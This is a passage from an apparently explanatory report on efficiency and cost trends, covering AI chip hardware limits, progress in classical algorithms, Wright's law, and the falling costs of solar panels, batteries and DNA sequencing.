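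One change is to calculate with fewer bits. The basic method of multiplying two numbers combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the circuit grows with the square of the number of bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors and a 16-bit one about 4,800. Neural networks tolerate the resulting rounding errors well, and researchers have trained some with as few as 4 bits. These savings will run out, however, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings and only two more are possible.

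Specialised circuits save power by cutting overhead. An ordinary processor uses many of its transistors to control which operations run next. A GPU shares this control logic among many arithmetic units, and dedicated AI chips such as Google's TPU share it more widely but are useful for fewer tasks. According to the electronics company ALLPCB, a GPU's specialised "tensor" circuits perform 16-bit arithmetic at roughly 10 times the speed of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. This speedup combines the gains from lower precision and specialised circuits.

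Chips still have overhead to remove. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve this kind of arithmetic, that third is about ten times what a bare multiplier needs.

#### Memory and networking

Fetching a number from memory often takes far more energy than calculating with it. Ho and colleagues collected illustrative figures in which a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from the chip's external memory takes about 5 picojoules. Reading a whole 16-bit number therefore uses over 500 times as much energy as one operation on it.

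Memory speed matters a great deal for language models. To write one token for one user, a chip has to read every active parameter, but it performs only two operations with each. If it serves 100 users in one batch, they can share much of the reading. Faster memory also helps, but memory speed has improved slowly. According to ALLPCB, the speed at which chips can read memory doubles every 4.1 years, while computing speed doubles every 2.3 years. Over a decade, memory speed therefore grows 5-fold and computing speed 20-fold.

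Networking lets a group of chips hold a model that is too big for any one of them. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system links 72 GPUs so they can share parameters and intermediate results quickly. Nvidia reports that when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on long programming tasks, this system produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as a machine with eight older H200 chips. With Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, it produces up to 80 times as much.

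These are a seller's best cases, but the gap between them seems to reflect whether each model fits in the older machine's memory. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than the older machine's roughly 1.1 terabytes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 0.8 terabytes and fits. Much of the 80-fold gain probably comes from keeping the whole model within one fast network, an advantage that operations per second don't measure.

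### Capacity for AI agents

Comparing chips by operations per second has become misleading for this reason. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Jason Li introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published in November 2026, combined this index with chip sales data and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit computation had grown 2.6-fold.

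Agentic inference means running models that carry out long tasks in many steps, such as writing and testing software. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the model's cache can fill a chip's fast memory in long sessions, forcing the operator to move part of the cache to slower storage. Chips with more memory and better links therefore gain more on this work than expected from their arithmetic speed.

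Each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier, based on the ratio of the two growth figures (4.6/2.6). Neither figure measures efficiency by itself, because both include the purchase of more chips. The gain would probably have been smaller on short questions, which put less strain on memory.

### The Landauer limit

Computation, like steam power, has a limit that comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

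E = k·T·ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Before erasure the bit could be either 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one fixed value. The lost uncertainty has to go somewhere, and it goes into the random motion of the surroundings as heat.

Ordinary circuits constantly erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the output doesn't show which.

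*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* estimated in 2016 that a processor with 4.3 billion transistors might be within a factor of about 1,000 of the limit if every transistor discarded a bit in each cycle. Chips would close that gap in less than 18 years at Koomey's original pace, or in about 27 years if efficiency doubled every 2.7 years.

A computer could in principle avoid the limit by never erasing information. In reversible computing, each step keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, and the circuit recovers most of the energy instead of turning it into heat. AMD used a related idea in the clock circuit of its Piledriver processors in 2012 and cut energy use by 24 percent. A fully reversible processor would need a very different design, and Ho and colleagues consider the approach very hard to apply to standard digital circuits.

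### How much room conventional chips have left

An H100 uses about 250 million times the Landauer energy for each 16-bit operation, but most of that gap is out of reach for a conventional chip. Ho and colleagues estimated how much of it engineers could close by adding up the least energy that transistors and wires might need:

energy per operation = Q·N + c·L·N·V²

Q is the energy per transistor switch, N is the number of switches per operation, c is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the length of wire charged per switch, and V is the voltage.

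| Quantity | Assumed range for an ideal chip |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance of wire | a tenth of today's level to no change |
| Wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Even the lowest energy per switch is ten times the Landauer limit, because heat would keep randomly flipping bits stored with less energy. The researchers drew many random combinations of values from these ranges. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ when converted to 16-bit operations. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, they would reach that level in the early 2040s.

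The estimate is rough, with one standard deviation spanning about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. It is also optimistic because it counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out data transfers to and from memory, which take much of the energy in real chips. However, the 200-fold figure compares chips at the same precision, and a task that can move from 16 bits to 4 could gain up to 16 times more. The limit doesn't apply to chips that compute with light, perform calculations inside memory or use reversible logic.

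The purchase price is still the main cost of AI chips. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But if chips keep getting cheaper, electricity will make up more of the total and eventually limit how far it can fall. If chips were free and reached the estimated limit of energy efficiency, a 16-bit operation would cost about 2,300 times less than on an H100 bought in 2023, and any further fall would have to come from cheaper electricity.

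## Classical algorithms

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. Better chips make each calculation cheaper, while a better algorithm needs fewer calculations. Since the 1940s, computer scientists have kept finding better algorithms for tasks such as sorting lists, planning routes and scheduling. People design the steps of these "classical" algorithms, whereas a neural network learns its parameters from data.

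Classical algorithms are the closest precedent for algorithmic progress in AI. Watt's condenser saved coal only for mines that bought a new engine, but anyone can copy a published sorting method for free and run it on a machine they already own. Better methods for training neural networks spread the same way, although a developer has to pay for a new training run to benefit from them.

### Why gains grow with the size of the problem

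A simple way to sort a list is to go through it repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. A list of n items can need about n passes of n steps each, or n² steps. Merge sort instead splits the list into single items and merges them into sorted pairs, then fours, then eights, until one list remains. Because the pieces double in length each round, there are about log₂ n rounds of about n steps each, or n log₂ n steps in total.

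| Items in the list | Steps with n² | Steps with n log₂ n | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000-fold |

At a billion steps per second, the simple method takes 17 minutes to sort the longer list, while merge sort takes a fiftieth of a second. If computers doubled in speed every two years, hardware would need 13 years to match merge sort's speed gain on the shorter list and 31 years on the longer one.

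These counts leave out constant factors. If each step of merge sort took ten times as long, its advantage would shrink to 10-fold at 1,000 items and 5,000-fold at a million, and the simple method would be faster on lists of fewer than about 60 items. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale in a similar way.

### How 113 families of algorithms improved

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that, in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. The council's evidence came from a single kind of program. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tested the claim much more broadly. They used more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where each family contains all the algorithms that solve one problem textbooks treat as important.

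They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case number of steps as a function of n, for example from n² to n log n. They then calculated

improvement = steps with the old algorithm / steps with the new algorithm

yearly rate = improvement^(1/years) − 1

and compared the rates with the growth in processor performance between 1978 and 2017.

| Problem size (n) | Families that beat hardware | Median improvement per year |
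|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family improves faster than hardware only when n reaches about a trillion, but rates vary enormously between families. Just under half barely improved at any of these sizes, while 14 percent improved more than 11-fold a year on average. The first algorithm in that 14 percent typically took exponential time, meaning that each extra item multiplied the work. With 100 items, an algorithm whose work doubles with each item takes about 10³⁰ steps, while one that takes n³ steps needs only a million.

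Most algorithm families improved in a few large jumps. For example, one problem with uses in genetics is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first algorithm, in 1977, took n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 researchers had reduced this to n steps, a trillion-fold improvement for a list of a million numbers. No algorithm can improve on that bound, because any method has to read all n numbers.

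Such jumps have also become rarer. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families known by then, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical best, that the easy improvements had run out, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods.

Ignoring constant factors could have exaggerated the gains, so Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full number of steps for 65 percent of the algorithm families and found nearly the same results. A more important limitation for comparisons with AI is that the study covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. Neural networks give approximate answers, and their developers can trade accuracy for speed in ways that this measure doesn't capture.

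### Optimization solvers

The programs behind the council's claim were linear programming solvers. Linear programming finds the best plan when the costs and limits are all simple sums. For example, it can find the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses to several shops. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder.

A mixed-integer solver starts by ignoring the requirement that certain quantities be whole numbers. If the cheapest plan uses 2.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most two trucks and another with at least three. It keeps splitting, and drops any case that cannot beat the best plan found so far. Developers have sped this up with extra constraints that rule out fractional answers, steps that simplify the problem beforehand, and rules of thumb for finding good plans early. According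 to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), no single technique accounts for the total speedup.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch et al., 2022) separates the effect of better software from that of faster machines.

| Type of problem | Better software | Faster hardware | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 9-fold | 20-fold | 180-fold |
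| Mixed-integer programming | 50-fold | 20-fold | 1,000-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for a little over 40 percent of the first gain and a little under 60 percent of the second. Even the 50-fold gain works out to only about 1.2-fold a year, compared with roughly 3-fold for training language models. But these averages understate the progress, because modern solvers finish in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time.

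Other estimates are much higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup from software alone for mixed-integer solvers between 1991 and 2015, or about 1.8-fold a year. This period includes the 1990s, which Koch and colleagues did not cover.

Some of the evidence also comes from the industry. Hernandez and Brown describe a 21-year series of tests on fixed hardware that the chief executive of Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, designed and analysed. The executive had a reason to show large gains, but the tests stopped any search that ran too long, which probably made the older, slower solvers look faster than they were.

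Solvers are also an unusually favourable example. AI Impacts notes that mixed-integer programming drew attention because it had improved so much, and that progress on other optimization problems was less consistent.

### Old programs on new machines

In 2020, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared the effects of software and hardware more directly, using SAT solvers, which decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that both combinations solved a similar number of problems, which suggests that algorithms and hardware had improved performance by about the same amount over those two decades.

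Testing old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones matters because developers write programs for the machines of their day. A new program may run badly with little memory, and an old one may leave most of a modern processor idle.

Better software can greatly improve how well an old computer plays chess. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish reaches the same level on an ordinary PC processor from 1994. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives Stockfish 8 an Elo rating of about 3,400 on modern hardware and about 3,000 on a typical 1997 PC. A 400-point gap means that the stronger player should win about 91 percent of the available points.

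The follow-up estimates that the software gain was equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude more computing power, or about 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year over roughly twenty years. Rating lists are less useful for the reverse comparison. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found that a major list rated Stockfish 14 on a fairly modern processor but Fritz 5.32, from 1997, only on old machines. The difference between their ratings therefore reflects both hardware and software progress.

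*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers mixed-integer programming, SAT solving, chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, and parts of machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and they were fairly smooth from year to year. Sherry and Thompson found rare jumps instead, largely because the two studies measured different things. A working program combines many methods, and its developers can improve one of them in any year. Averaging over many test problems smooths the measured gains further.

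Software and hardware have improved at surprisingly similar rates. One explanation, from the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, is that there are always plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but researchers need faster computers to try them out. If so, faster hardware is partly responsible for software gains, even those measured in tests that hold the hardware fixed. Stockfish fits this explanation, since its developers check each proposed change by having versions of the program play thousands of games against each other.

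### Better bounds and faster programs

A theoretical bound describes how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows as the problem gets larger. Algorithms with better bounds are often faster on practical problems too, but linear programming is a well-known exception.

The usual method, simplex, moves from corner to corner of the region of possible plans. The ellipsoid method of 1979 offers a guarantee that simplex lacks, that the number of steps never grows exponentially. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) recounts that no implementation of the ellipsoid method performed well in practice, while new versions of simplex achieved "astonishing" results without that guarantee.

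The guarantee for the ellipsoid method had a flaw because the number of steps still grew with the number of digits in the data. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm without that flaw. This solved one of the main open problems in optimization. The history of the ellipsoid method is a reason to doubt that the algorithm will speed up real solvers.

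OpenAI also proved that, for some problems, even the shortest route between two corners is too long for the textbook version of simplex to be efficient. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts expects little practical effect. The smallest example has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, and real simplex programs use tricks that the proof does not cover, such as slightly changing the constraints.

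An improvement in a bound can be very small, as with the 3SUM problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Anthropic's Claude found an algorithm that takes n^1.9992 steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and extends it. Leaving out constants, the algorithm is faster by a factor of n^0.0008, or about 1 percent for a million numbers. A twofold saving would require about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The constants are also "enormous", so the algorithm would be far slower than the textbook method on any realistic list.

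Its theoretical importance is much greater. Computer scientists had already shown that many other problems can be converted into 3SUM or closely related problems, and had used these conversions as evidence that the problems were hard. Through the same conversions, one new algorithm now gives slightly better bounds for dozens of problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect that the exponents can be lowered further.

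An even more extreme case is the AI-generated algorithm that OpenAI used in October 2026 to disprove a standard assumption about the difficulty of SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

A program can also become much faster with no change in its bound. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices (tables of numbers). A simple loop in the programming language Python took over two minutes, while NumPy, a standard software library, took 0.04 seconds, which is more than 3,000 times faster. Such libraries use compiled code and arrange the work to suit the chip's memory, but the number of multiplications still grows as n³ for n-by-n matrices.

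### Proved floors and long stalls

For some problems, mathematicians have proved that the best known algorithms leave almost no room for improvement. A list of n items can be in n! possible orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1), and in the worst case each comparison rules out at most half of the orders that remain. Sorting a million items by comparison therefore takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort needs at most 19 million, which is within 3 percent of that minimum.

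Without a proof that a faster algorithm is impossible, a long period of little progress is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems. About two years before the new 3SUM algorithm, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch noted that experts widely believed nobody could beat n² by even a small power of n. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* shows that Gasarch's note offered little support for this belief beyond the failure of many earlier attempts.

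Progress on matrix multiplication had similarly stalled before a lower bound was proved. The ordinary method takes n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the later improvements. The exponent fell to 2.807 in 1969 and 2.376 in 1990, then only to 2.3712 by August 2026. That October, OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. A month later, OpenAI proved that any method using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Methods that work on individual bits might still be faster.

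Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. The proven lower bound on the number of operations applies to multiplying two given matrices exactly. It does not set a minimum for AI, because a developer can use smaller matrices, fewer of them or less precise numbers and still get the same benchmark score. No one has proved a comparable lower bound on the computation needed to reach a given score.

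The history of classical algorithms is a reason to expect uneven progress in AI. An average yearly rate would have been a poor forecast for most of the 113 algorithm families, and AI already shows similar differences between tasks. Small models have improved quickly at mathematics and coding but have barely improved at recalling obscure facts. The transformer was a large jump of the kind that Sherry and Thompson found in some families, and the timing of the next such jump is just as hard to predict.

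## Solar panels, batteries and DNA sequencing

Solar panels and batteries have become cheaper fairly steadily for decades, by roughly 10 to 16 percent a year. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell more than 900-fold in just over four years and then almost levelled off. Many researchers link the steady declines to growing production rather than the passing of time, a distinction that also matters for AI.

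### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Paul Wright showed that an aeroplane became cheaper to build as a factory made more of the same model. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, Wright looked only at better manufacturing of a fixed design. Later researchers applied the same pattern, now known as Wright's law, to whole technologies:

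cost = a × (cumulative production)^−b

Cumulative production is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first one, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 percent, then 2^−b = 0.8, and b is about 0.32. When the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51. The 1,024th, after ten doublings, costs $11. Cutting the cost by another 20 percent would then take 1,024 more units, compared with one for the first cut.

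*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) sets out the usual reasoning that companies gain experience as they produce more and use it to make improvements that lower costs. The rival view is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much the industry produces. Researchers often call this a generalised Moore's law.

The two are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, Wright's law becomes

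cost = constant × e^(−b·g·t)

which is a steady fall over time. Suppose cumulative production doubles every two years. A 20 percent fall per doubling is then a fall of 10.6 percent a year, and both laws fit the data perfectly. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Large swings in production growth would help separate the two laws, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that adding up production over many years smooths most of the swings away.

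The laws give very different forecasts if growth stops. Suppose yearly output in the same example stays flat from now on. Under Wright's law, the next three doublings, which would halve the cost, take about 20 years instead of six. If cost depends only on time, it still halves in about six years. Subsidising buyers would therefore lower future costs under Wright's law, but not if cost depends only on time. Falling costs can also raise output, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

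Estimates of AI efficiency also measure progress by date, so they have the same ambiguity. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, while the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell roughly 3-fold a year. If the industry's total training compute also grew 4.1-fold a year and caused the whole gain, each doubling of that total cut the compute needed by about 42 percent. Slowing the total's growth to 1.5-fold a year would then reduce the yearly efficiency gain to about 1.4-fold. If time alone drove progress, the gain would stay at 3-fold.

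### Solar panels

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that a silicon solar panel cost $29.07 per watt of capacity to make in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. The cost fell 27-fold over those 32 years, halving about every 6.7 years. Since the 1970s, it has fallen about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative capacity.

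*Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026) reports that Chinese panels sold for $0.11 per watt by September 2026. American buyers paid $0.30, and more than $0.40 by December after new trade rules, according to *US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules* (2026). Prices were also rising in other major markets, even though factories could still make more panels than buyers wanted.

To find what caused the earlier fall, Kavlak and colleagues wrote the cost per watt as an engineering formula. In simplified form it is

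cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + running the factory) / (watts per panel × yield)

Yield is the share of production that passes inspection. The cost of running the factory includes labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, and the researchers assumed that doubling a factory's size cuts this cost per panel by 17 percent. They then calculated how much each change had contributed.

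| Change | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher panel efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

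Panel efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity, rose from 8 to 15.2 percent. A panel of the same size therefore gave almost twice as many watts, which nearly halved every cost per watt. Manufacturers also thinned silicon wafers from 0.5 to 0.18 millimetres and wasted less silicon making them. A typical factory made 1 megawatt of panels a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012.

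The figures for the whole period understate the effect of larger factories because they are shares of the fall in dollars, and $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. The cost fell by a factor of 7 before 2001 and by a factor of almost 4 afterwards. Weighting the two periods by these factors would raise the share of larger factories from 11 percent to about a fifth.

#### Research, scale and routine learning

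Kavlak and colleagues also grouped the changes by the kind of activity behind them. Research and development by governments and companies accounted for 59 percent of the fall, and economies of scale for 22 percent. Learning by doing, which they define as small improvements from repeating routine production, accounted for only 7 percent. Its share could be higher if routine experience also helped manufacturers use less silicon and make larger wafers.

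These shares depend heavily on the model. An earlier study by Nemet attributed 46 percent of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, compared with 8 percent in the study by Kavlak and colleagues. Nemet assumed that all costs fall as factories grow, while Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for costs other than materials.

Production growth still mattered, because a larger market pays for research and bigger factories. Governments created much of that market. Some guaranteed a price for solar electricity through feed-in tariffs, and others required utilities to get a share of their power from renewable sources. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that such policies accounted for about 60 percent of the fall in cost, assuming companies did half of the research. Even if company research had achieved nothing, the policies would still account for close to a third.

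Another part of the fall in solar panel costs, at most 23 percent according to Kavlak and colleagues, came from developments outside the solar industry. Panel makers borrowed the chip industry's methods for growing and slicing silicon, and until the mid-2000s they mostly used wafers that chip makers had rejected. When solar demand outgrew this supply, silicon prices rose between 2005 and 2008, until producers expanded.

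AI has a similar link between sales and progress. Revenue and investment pay for research and more chips, and AI developers first relied on graphics chips that another industry had paid to develop. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, though, so routine manufacturing experience can make chips and data centres cheaper but not the model itself. If AI follows Wright's law, it is probably because a growing market pays for more research and larger experiments.

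Some sources of improvement also run out. Solar manufacturing yield had reached 95 percent by 2012 and cannot exceed 100. Kavlak and colleagues calculated that tenfold larger factories, perfect yield and a 25 percent improvement in every other variable would together reduce the cost to 44 percent of its 2012 level, or about $0.48 per watt. The Chinese price has since fallen to less than a quarter of that, although oversupply explains an unknown part of the difference.

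### Batteries

Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) collected 25 series of cell costs and prices and found that the inflation-adjusted price per kilowatt-hour of storage had fallen about 97 percent since then. Between 1992 and 2016 it fell 13 percent a year.

Over the same years, the price fell 20 percent with each doubling of the total number of cells made and 40 percent with each doubling of total patent filings. Time, production and patents all fitted the price data well, so the fits alone cannot show which drove the decline.

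A learning rate, the percentage fall in price per doubling, also depends on how fast production grew. Cylindrical cells fell in price at almost the same yearly rate as all cells, but their learning rate was 24 percent instead of 20 because their production doubled fewer times. Earlier studies had reported learning rates from 14 to 30 percent, and Ziegler and Trancik reproduced nearly this whole range by changing the start and end years. When they extended the price trends used in those studies, the year when cells would reach $20 per kilowatt-hour ranged from 2015 to 2042.

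Price per kilowatt-hour also leaves out improvements in quality, as the old price indexes for light did. Batteries now store more energy in the same space, which matters in phones and cars. When that improvement is included, the yearly price decline is 17 percent instead of 13 percent.

#### Why battery cells became cheaper

*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) compared cylindrical cells from the late 1990s with similar ones from the early 2010s. About 38 percent of the fall in cost came from packing more charge into each cell, which spreads the cost of the casing, other parts and assembly over more energy. Cheaper materials for the cathode (the positive electrode) accounted for 18 percent, and lower non-material costs accounted for 14 percent.

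Research and development accounted for more than half of the fall in battery costs, mostly through advances in chemistry and materials science. Economies of scale came second, according to MIT News. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that batteries improved quickly partly because chemists can combine many different electrode materials and electrolytes. They also warn that increasing production does not always help, because a large market can favour the established chemistry and shut out better ones too early.

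#### Price rises in 2022 and 2026

The research firm BloombergNEF tracks the price of complete battery packs, which contain many cells. The average price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher, who heads its transport research. On average, it fell 16 percent a year, halving every four years.

The decline was not continuous. Ziegler and Trancik found brief rises in cell prices around 1995 and 2008, and pack prices rose in 2022, when lithium and other battery metals had become much more expensive. Pack prices rose again in 2026, by 5 percent to $117 per kilowatt-hour, Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. The 2025 price is equivalent to $111 in 2026 dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), and packs still cost 92 percent less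 than in 2010.

Demand for batteries that store power for electricity grids and data centres was higher than expected in 2026, and some cells were in short supply. Raw materials also became more expensive, and governments raised tariffs and taxes. The average price rose 16 percent in North America, to $145, but only 2 percent in China, to $88. In Europe it fell 4 percent, to $130.

A year earlier, in *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), BloombergNEF had forecast that prices would fall again in 2026. It attributed the 2025 decline partly to excess factory capacity and intense competition. Prices of packs for stationary storage fell 45 percent in 2025, then rose 23 percent in 2026. Changes this large within a year reflect supply, demand and profit margins much more than technical progress.

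BloombergNEF now expects prices to fall in 2027 (陆, 2026, *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*). An executive at the Chinese company Envision says lithium carbonate has dropped from about 210,000 to 80,000 yuan a tonne, enough to cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15 percent. China will also end a tax rebate on battery exports in January 2027 and double its new 2 percent battery tax that September. These changes will offset part of the saving.

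### DNA sequencing

Sequencing a genome means reading the order of its chemical letters, called bases. A human genome has about 3 billion of them. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has published the cost of sequencing since 2001 at the large centres it funds. The figures include labour, chemicals, overheads and machines, with the price of each machine spread over three years. According to NHGRI, they leave out most of the later data analysis.

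The machines read short fragments, so laboratories read each part of the genome several times to catch errors and fit the pieces together. The number of times is called coverage. NHGRI estimates

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

and does not track the bills for actual genomes. For much of the period, the centres worked mostly on other things, such as the genomes of chimpanzees, chickens and honeybees.

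#### The fall from 2008

Until October 2007, the figures cover Sanger sequencing, the older method, which reads fragments of 500 to 600 bases. The new machines read huge numbers of fragments at once, but the fragments are much shorter, at 75 to 150 bases in the most successful designs. NHGRI had helped prepare for the change by funding new sequencing methods through its $1,000 Genome Program, starting in 2004.

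Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of sequencing a genome fell 21-fold, from $7.1 million to $343,000, while the cost per million bases fell 104-fold, from $397 to $3.81. The two differ because short fragments are harder to piece together, so NHGRI raised the assumed coverage from 6 to 30, and each genome then required five times as much sequencing. Falling AI prices per token can likewise overstate the saving per task if each task uses more tokens.

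NHGRI's method makes the fall in sequencing costs look more sudden than it was. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the centres had tested new machines earlier, but NHGRI left them out of the published costs until January 2008. The later figures also assume that laboratories can compare their fragments with the existing human reference genome, which is easier than assembling a new one. The first draft of that reference cost about $300 million.

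#### The plateau and weak competition

From January 2012 to April 2015, the cost fell only from $7,666 to $4,211, a factor of about 1.2 a year. Illumina, a Californian maker of sequencing machines, had quickly come to dominate the market. By the start of 2013, NHGRI no longer collected figures for the two rival systems.

Weak competition probably contributed to the plateau. NHGRI's costs include what laboratories pay for machines and chemicals, and therefore the supplier's profit. A company without strong rivals has little reason to cut its prices. In mid-2015 the cost suddenly fell threefold, to $1,363, after Illumina released its HiSeq X Ten system. The chemistry was largely the same, and the gain came from running many machines in parallel. A large saving had therefore been possible without a new scientific method, but this does not prove that Illumina held it back. The new machines may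 have taken years to develop, and the easiest gains from the change of method had already come.

The published series ends in May 2022 at $562 per genome. Companies have since competed to offer a genome for under $100, according to Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs*. Complete Genomics, which sells sequencing machines, notes that these headline prices cover only the chemicals. They exclude labour, equipment and data storage, so they are not directly comparable with NHGRI's $562. Medical uses can also cost more, since some cancer tests need more than 90-fold coverage, three times what NHGRI assumes.

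#### Sequencing costs and production

NHGRI also published how much DNA its centres had sequenced in total, which makes it possible to compare the costs with Wright's law.

| Period | Fall in cost per genome | Halving time | Growth in total output | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001–October 2007 | 13-fold | 20 months | 35-fold | 40% |
| October 2007–January 2012 | 930-fold | 5 months | 1,000-fold | 50% |
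| January 2012–May 2022 | 14-fold | 33 months | 35-fold | 40% |

The cost fell about six times as fast in the middle period as in the last when measured by time, but the difference is small when measured by production. Under Wright's law, much of the slowdown happened because output was growing more slowly.

That explanation is doubtful, because the new machines clearly caused the boom in output as well as the fall in cost. The output figures also leave out sequencing before 2001, which makes the early growth look too large, and cover only the centres that NHGRI funded. If sequencing grew faster elsewhere after 2012, the true fall in cost per doubling of output in the last period was smaller.

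#### A fast fall that stalled

Between October 2007 and October 2009, the cost of sequencing a genome fell 100-fold, or 10-fold a year, about as fast as the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen recently. The decline then slowed, and in October 2012 a genome cost $6,618 rather than the $70 that the earlier trend would have predicted.

Weak competition is less of a risk for AI models, because many companies sell models of similar ability and anyone can host an open-weight one. The AI chip market is more like the sequencing market, because developers depend heavily on Nvidia. A dominant chip supplier could keep hardware prices high, but it could not stop developers from finding methods that need less computation.

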